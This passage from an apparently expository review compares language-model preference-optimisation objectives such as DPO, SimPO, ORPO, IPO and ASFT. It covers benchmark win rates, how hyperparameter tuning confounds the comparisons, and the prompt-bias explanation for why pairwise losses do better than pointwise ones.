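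Results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama were mixed. Pairwise objectives scored higher on Arena-Hard, but the half-point difference in length-controlled win rate could be due to chance. There was no real difference on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. On Reddit summaries, a pointwise objective, APO-zero, came first. Seven of the eight objectives won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87%.

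Two pairs of objectives allow the cleanest comparisons. Without their SFT terms, ORPO and ASFT use the same log-odds, but ORPO puts them in a pairwise loss and ASFT in a pointwise loss. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ORPO reached 28.3% and ASFT 20.8%. DPO applies the same logistic loss as ORPO to a different score, and it reached 26.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the difference between DPO and ORPO is within the noise. DPO and ORPO were also level on mathematics.

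The choice of score can still matter. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried AlphaPO's score and the forward-KL version of f-DPO with both kinds of loss. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, AlphaPO reached 31.6% with a pairwise loss and 29.2% with a pointwise one, which fits the pattern. Forward KL reached 28.4% and 27.5%. Replacing DPO's logarithm with the forward-KL formula lowered the result by 4.4 points, while switching forward KL from a pairwise to a pointwise loss lowered it by only 0.9. They searched fewer learning rates for forward KL, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. Their conclusion that the score is secondary holds for log-ratios, average log-probabilities and log-odds, but fails for at least one other formula.

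KTO, the best-known pointwise objective, was not in the study. It did finish behind DPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' set-ups.

### Does prompt bias explain the difference?

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the advantage of pairwise losses by how they treat prompt-specific bias, the average score of all responses to a prompt. A pointwise loss directly pushes the model to change this average, but a pairwise loss does not. For example, if the preferred response scores +6 and the rejected one +3, ASFT's pointwise loss still pushes the rejected one down hard, even though the preferred one is already well ahead.

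Removing the bias uses some of the model's capacity. On a very easy task, the model has capacity to spare, so pointwise losses catch up with pairwise ones. On a very hard task, the model is too weak to remove the bias, and both kinds of loss do equally badly. The difference should therefore appear at intermediate difficulty, which is where the paper places the Llama 8B and Mistral results.

One experiment compared the losses on tiny networks that receive two numbers, a prompt $x$ and the observed quality of a response. One version of the task added 0.9 to the quality of both responses whenever $x$ was below 0.5. All the losses gave the same accuracy at every network size when this bias was absent. When it was present, pairwise losses ranked new pairs more accurately than the other losses in networks with three hidden units, but the results overlapped with one hidden unit and converged with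 more than four.

The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but its design favours pairwise losses. Unlike a language model, the network receives the observed quality as an input, so it can rank every pair correctly by outputting that value and ignoring the prompt. To satisfy a pointwise loss, it must also use the prompt to work out how much to subtract.

They also measured bias in the trained language models. Their statistic compares the variance of the prompts' average scores with the variance of all the scores. It ranges from −1, when every prompt has the same average, to 1, when the two responses to each prompt always score the same. For example, if the two responses to one prompt score 5 and 3, and those to another score 1 and −1, the averages are 4 and 0, which have a variance of 4. All four scores together have a variance of 5, so the statistic is 2 × 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. For the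 8-billion-parameter Llama, the statistic was higher after pairwise training, as the account predicts. The results for the 3-billion-parameter models were mixed.

That finding confirms that pointwise losses reduce bias, as their formulas already imply, but it doesn't show that this reduction makes them less accurate. The explanation is also hard to refute, because a tie between the two kinds of loss can mean that the task was either too easy or too hard. A stronger test would measure difficulty separately and predict the gap before training. Gorbatovski and colleagues restrict their claims to fixed sets of preference pairs, and a model that keeps generating new pairs might behave differently. Their win rates come from AI judges, though the mathematics results, where a program can check the answers, show the same pattern.

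### Where the two comparisons conflict

Both studies trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback, the first using Llama 3 and the second Llama 3.1. Between the first study and the second, SimPO's win rate rose from 22.0% to 27.7%, DPO's from 18.2% to 26.8%, IPO's from 14.4% to 28.2% and ORPO's from 12.2% to 28.3%. The gap between the best and worst of the four shrank from 9.8 points to about 1.5. On Mistral 7B, where both studies started from a base model and used the same two datasets, IPO's win rate rose from 11.8% to 24.5%, but SimPO's rose only from 21.5% to 23.1%.

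The newer Llama and other details of the recipe may explain why all the objectives improved, but not why the others improved so much more than SimPO. Tuning probably explains part of the difference. Meng and colleagues tuned every objective and stressed how much this matters, but the smallest $\beta$ they tried for DPO was 0.01. The later study's best values were 0.003 for Llama 8B and 0.005 for Mistral. For IPO, the smallest $\tau$ they tried was 0.01, and the later study's best was 0.001 for both models.

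The ideal gaps show what these settings mean. Take two 200-token responses, with 80% of people preferring the first, and divide each loss's ideal gap by the length:

| Objective | Widest gap per token in the 2024 search | Gap per token at the later study's best setting |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| IPO | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| SimPO | 1.08 (the setting chosen for Llama-3 Base) | 1.7 |

The IPO figures assume that both studies used the published loss, which sums over tokens. In the 2024 comparison, SimPO's loss encouraged a much wider separation than the DPO or IPO loss did at any setting tried. In the later one, all three losses encouraged separations of similar size and produced models of similar quality. Much of the apparent effect of the formula may therefore have come from scale. Meng and colleagues themselves observed that a smaller $\beta$ could raise the win rate in the Mistral Base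 set-up, even though it let the policy move further from the reference model.

ORPO was at a disadvantage for a different reason. To make the comparison fair, Meng and colleagues started it from the same SFT models as the other objectives, but they kept the SFT term in its loss. In the later study, this setup reached only 13.4%, compared with 24.1% without the term.

The later study is also unbalanced, to SimPO's disadvantage. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ for SimPO, with one learning rate and a fixed ratio of margin to $\beta$, but six values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO. SimPO's best result on mathematics came with $\beta=20$, the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have done better.

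The two papers conflict only in part. In the later study, SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard result on both larger models, with 21.5% on Llama 8B (DPO had 19.0%) and 22.3% on Mistral (IPO had 15.9%), although the margins of error for SimPO and DPO on Llama 8B overlap. The later study did not include the Instruct set-ups, in which a finished chat model learns from its own answers. SimPO led DPO by 4.4 and 5.3 points in those set-ups, and nobody has shown that wider tuning of DPO would close the gaps. Gorbatovski and colleagues also did not test SimPO without its division by length, so their results do not contradict the evidence that training with a summed log-probability works badly.

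They also found that objectives based on log-ratios, which use a reference model, were less likely to deteriorate when the learning rate was large relative to $\beta$, though their best results were no better than those of reference-free objectives. DPO and IPO did better than the others when SFT had used only 1% to 5% of UltraChat. With about 10% of the dataset, all the objectives reached at least 95% of their full-data results.

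### Other comparisons

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO and SimPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, using pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model the rejected one. The search for SimPO's settings covered two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Over eleven benchmarks, SimPO averaged 62.4% and DPO 63.4%. Most of that difference came from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4% and DPO 36.1%, reversing the advantage SimPO had there with a different model and dataset.

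Other experiments test a score between the two, DPO's log-ratio divided by length. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and this length-normalised DPO on an early SFT model with UltraFeedback. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall, so the released models were trained with it. Im and colleagues found little difference between summing the log-ratio and averaging it. On AlpacaEval 1, an easier predecessor of AlpacaEval 2, DPO's win rates for their three models were 94.7%, 91.7% and 79.6%, and length-normalised DPO's were 93.0%, 91.3% and 78.4%. Length normalisation matters much less for a log-ratio than it did for SimPO's plain log-probability, perhaps because the reference model already removes most of the length effect.

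*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 alternatives, each used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with five random seeds and tested on GSM8K. None beat DPO by a statistically significant amount, and SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first with 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT.

This reversal is weak evidence about SimPO's score. Li did not tune the alternatives and ran SimPO with $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. These settings make the margin equivalent to a difference of 5 in average log-probability, while the settings Meng and colleagues chose correspond to between 0.12 and 0.8. SimPO's lead over SFT at 7 billion parameters also depends on how the test extracts answers. The test requires an exact format, which the SimPO model followed unusually well. With more flexible extraction,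 SimPO's result falls to about 81% and SFT's rises to about 80%. The finding of "no significant difference" is weak because the correction for 19 comparisons is so strict that ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant after it.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B with DPO, KTO and ORPO from the same SFT model and evaluated several qualities separately. On prompts unlike the training data, DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers, and ORPO was the weakest of the alignment methods on safety. They describe ORPO as inheriting limitations of SFT. They kept ORPO's SFT term, so the two-stage results above suggest that this term, rather than the log-odds, may be responsible.

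*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest search, which covered 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs, with the same computing budget for each algorithm. DPO and IPO were both among the best. Both use the log-ratio as their score, and this version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the result is mainly evidence that both losses work well with that score. The models had only 2 billion parameters, and the AI judge was correct about 70% of the time.

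### From the quality of the text to the meaning of the score

DPO did not produce clearly better models than two-stage ORPO, even though DPO's log-ratio estimates the raters' reward if training succeeds and ORPO's log-odds have no such link to RLHF. This suggests that a good policy does not require an accurate estimate of the reward, and that these formulas matter mainly for how they shape training. Each formula determines which probabilities the loss raises or lowers and how strongly, and several of them move the probabilities in useful directions.

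The tuned settings support this reading. With $\beta=0.003$, a log-ratio gap of 50 gives a predicted preference of only 54%, even though the policy has changed the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of $e^{50}$. A developer who picks such a value because it gives the best win rate is not matching it to how often people prefer one response to the other.

But none of this shows that the formulas rank answers equally well. Ranking accuracy depends on both the policy and the formula used to score answers, while a win rate depends only on the policy. When Lambert and colleagues removed the reference model from the scores of 14 DPO models, accuracy on RewardBench fell. Comparing win rates could not have revealed this drop, because the models had not changed and would have written the same answers.

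SimPO's gains in 2024 likewise do not establish that average log-probability estimates people's preferences better than a log-ratio does, since much of the gain came from the margin and perhaps from the narrow search for DPO. Models with similar win rates can also have different policies. Two models can each win 28% of comparisons but on different questions, and they can score responses differently when neither would write them. To find out whether the formulas also rank responses equally well, researchers would have to tune models under one protocol and score the same held-out pairs with each formula. Gorbatovski and colleagues report ranking accuracy for their tiny networks but not for their language models.
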